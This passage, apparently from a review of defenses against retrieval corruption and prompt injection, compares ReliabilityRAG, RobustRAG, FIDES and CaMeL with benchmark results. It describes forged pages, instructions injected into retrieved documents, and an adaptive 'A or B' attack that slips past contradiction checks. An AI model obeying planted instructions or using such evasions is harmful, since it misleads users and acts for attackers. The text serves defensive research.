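ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here m is the number of honest documents, e is about 2.718, μ is a small constant below ½, and δ is a small constant between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance that the selected set contains a forged document shrinks exponentially as k grows.

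With ten documents, two of them forged, m is 8. If μ is ¼, the comparison model must wrongly report contradictions in fewer than 3.1% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 23% of real conflicts. With 100 documents and 20 forgeries, the first limit falls to 0.3%, so the condition gets harder to meet as the collection grows. The comparison model the researchers used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures are for a broader task and don't show that the model meets the limits.

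The theorem applies only when k is large enough, so the team also simulated small collections with ε₁ = 5% and ε₂ = 20% or 40%. The chance of selecting a forged document stayed near zero until about 3 of 10 or 7 of 20 documents were forged.

Both the proof and the simulation treat the comparison model's errors as independent. But an attacker who finds wording that hides one contradiction may be able to hide all of them, just as they could redraft a page until a judge accepts it. The method also assumes that honest documents agree and that the forged answer contradicts them. But accurate, one-sided passages like those Wu and Saxena planted may not contradict the honest documents at all.

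The limit on forged documents applies to those relevant to the question. In the study's collections, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. At those rates, ten search results include two or three such documents, so three forged pages that agree could match or outnumber them.

### Sampling larger collections

For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw small samples instead of comparing every document. Each document has a weight based on its rank or on an outside score such as PageRank. The system draws two documents according to these weights and answers the question from them. It does this 20 times, then applies the graph method to the 20 answers.

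In the tests with 50 documents, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The first therefore had about 10% of the total weight, the 25th had 0.8% and the last had 0.06%. If forged documents have a total weight of η, the chance that a sample of s documents contains none is:

(1 − η)ˢ

One forgery at the top gives η = 0.1, so a sample of two is clean 81% of the time. The researchers calculate a probability of at least 97.9% that at least half of the 20 samples will be clean.

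In practice, this often didn't keep out a top-ranked forgery. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news events, the forged document was in the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th, and 0.8% when it ranked last. One likely reason is that many honest documents were irrelevant. The system drops samples that produce no answer, so the forgery accounts for a much larger share of those that remain.

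### RobustRAG and voting without rank

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, an earlier method that also answers from separate documents. It divides the passages into groups and has a model answer from each group. The researchers regard rank and timestamps as open to manipulation, so RobustRAG doesn't rely on either.

RobustRAG can combine the answers in two ways. The first counts how many answers contain each keyword, then gives the model only the common keywords and asks for a final answer. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't add to its count. For burns, "cool water" might appear in four answers and "ice" in one. The second combines the model's probabilities for each next word. A probability can't exceed 1, so one forged passage has limited influence.

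These limits make a stronger guarantee possible. For some questions, the researchers can prove that the answer will meet a minimum quality no matter what the attacker writes in a fixed number of passages, even if the attacker knows the whole system. On RealtimeQA, one version answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly under attack. In the attacks the researchers ran, attack success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee instead depends on error rates that an attacker may be able to raise.

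Neither method can work if forged passages that agree with each other outnumber the useful genuine ones. RobustRAG also loses information when it reduces an answer to keywords, which hurts long answers most.

### How the two methods performed

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on ten documents, one of which made false statements. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the first two sets and, for the biographies, a quality score from 0 to 100 that GPT-4o assigned.

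| Question set and method | No attack | Forged document first | Forged document last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defense | 77.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Natural Questions, no defense | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
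| Biographies, no defense | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack and kept most of it under attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was clearest on biographies, because it passes whole documents to the answering model. The RealtimeQA test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance. On TriviaQA, ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG tied at 60.4% when the forged document came first, while AstuteRAG, which draws on the model's own knowledge, reached 66.4%.

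ReliabilityRAG also did better than RobustRAG against several forgeries in a test where every honest document contained the answer. When the four lowest-ranked of ten documents carried injected instructions, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with Mistral-7B, compared with 26% for RobustRAG.

These tests show what the method can do with a useful ranking, but not how well a search engine's ranking keeps forgeries out. The researchers placed the forged documents at chosen ranks. They also reordered Google's results with a model that scores how well each text matches the question, because the snippets were often cut short. The ranking was therefore partly based on text that an attacker controls.

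Another test suggests that detecting contradictions explains only part of ReliabilityRAG's benefit. The researchers reversed each of the comparison model's verdicts with 50% probability, making them uninformative. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG still answered 51% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly when an injected instruction came last, compared with 12% for the undefended system and 60% for the normal method. Much of the improvement may come from dropping irrelevant documents or simply using fewer documents.

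The team also tried one adaptive attack on the sampling version. If the right answer was A and the attacker wanted B, the planted instruction made the model answer "A or B", which rarely counts as a contradiction of A. At the top rank, the share of questions where the forged document was selected rose from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the answering model often answered A. A page that recommends ice for minor burns and cool water for serious ones might do more harm, because the two recommendations are compatible.

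### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Another approach restricts what a text can make an agent do, without judging whether the text is credible. Information-flow control labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and tracks the labels as the agent uses the data. Anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026) states the basic rule that the system permits an action only if the model's decision to take it depends entirely on trusted inputs.

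*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that follows this approach. One model, the planner, chooses which tools to use. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a variable name. A second model, with no access to tools, can read the text and write a summary, which FIDES stores under another name. The planner can pass the summary to a tool without reading it.

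Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize the five burn pages and email the summary to a relative. The planner gets the address from the user and never reads the pages, so an instruction hidden in the forged page can't redirect the email, however official the page looks.

Some tasks require a decision based on the untrusted text, such as creating a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. An attacker can still control that answer, and a yes to the question about ice is enough for the attack to succeed.

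Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. An ordinary GPT-4o agent fell to 152 attacks, while FIDES with its rules enforced fell to none. Without the rules, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded, so hiding text from the planner wasn't enough. The table shows how much FIDES reduced the number of completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
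|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. That was still better than the ordinary agent with the same rules, which completed 42%. Stronger models complete more tasks because they handle the stored variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules rose from 8 to 16 points. Both models are old, so the drop in completion may be smaller with current ones.

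A better model couldn't recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A genuine bill and a forged one both contain a request for payment, and FIDES blocks the payment in either case if the decision to pay depends on an untrusted file.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL, a similar design in which a model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python and software checks each tool call based on where the data came from. General permissions alone are weaker because, if they allow email, a hidden order can still make an agent send private data in a plausible message. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the planning model.

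These designs protect much less against false evidence than against hidden instructions. FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless, so the summary of the burn pages can still recommend ice. Costa and colleagues did not count some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes, including those that changed a text without changing the agent's plan. That exclusion makes sense for a test of unauthorized actions, but it leaves out attacks like the forged burn page, which is meant to change what the summary says.

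The rules also depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. In practice, builders have to decide which sources to trust. Mail servers can use DMARC to authenticate a sender's address, for example, but a trusted colleague can still forward a false claim.

### Using a text score with other signals

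A text-based score is safer when it can lower a document's standing but can't raise it above the level of its source. The rule from Pan and colleagues does this by taking the lower of the text's level and the source's level. Suppose a hospital's site has a source level of 3 and an unknown site has a level of 1. A forged page on the unknown site stays at 1 however well it reads. A careless post on a better-known site can still score below that site's level.

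This rule also takes points from honest writers with awkward prose and keeps even an accurate page on the unknown site at 1. A builder can reduce the second problem by having the system look for independent support for a low-rated claim before discarding it.

A system might also use the score to check the worst-looking pages first, which would catch careless misinformation with little effort. It would still need to check any claim that could change the answer or lead to an action, even on a well-written page, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by improving the prose.

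Some text measures, such as fluency, are unlikely to help even in this limited role. Zhang and colleagues tested filters that look for awkward or improbable wording, a common defense against planted text. The planted snippets were more fluent than ordinary users' posts, so removing the least fluent text would have discarded more of the honest posts than of the planted ones.
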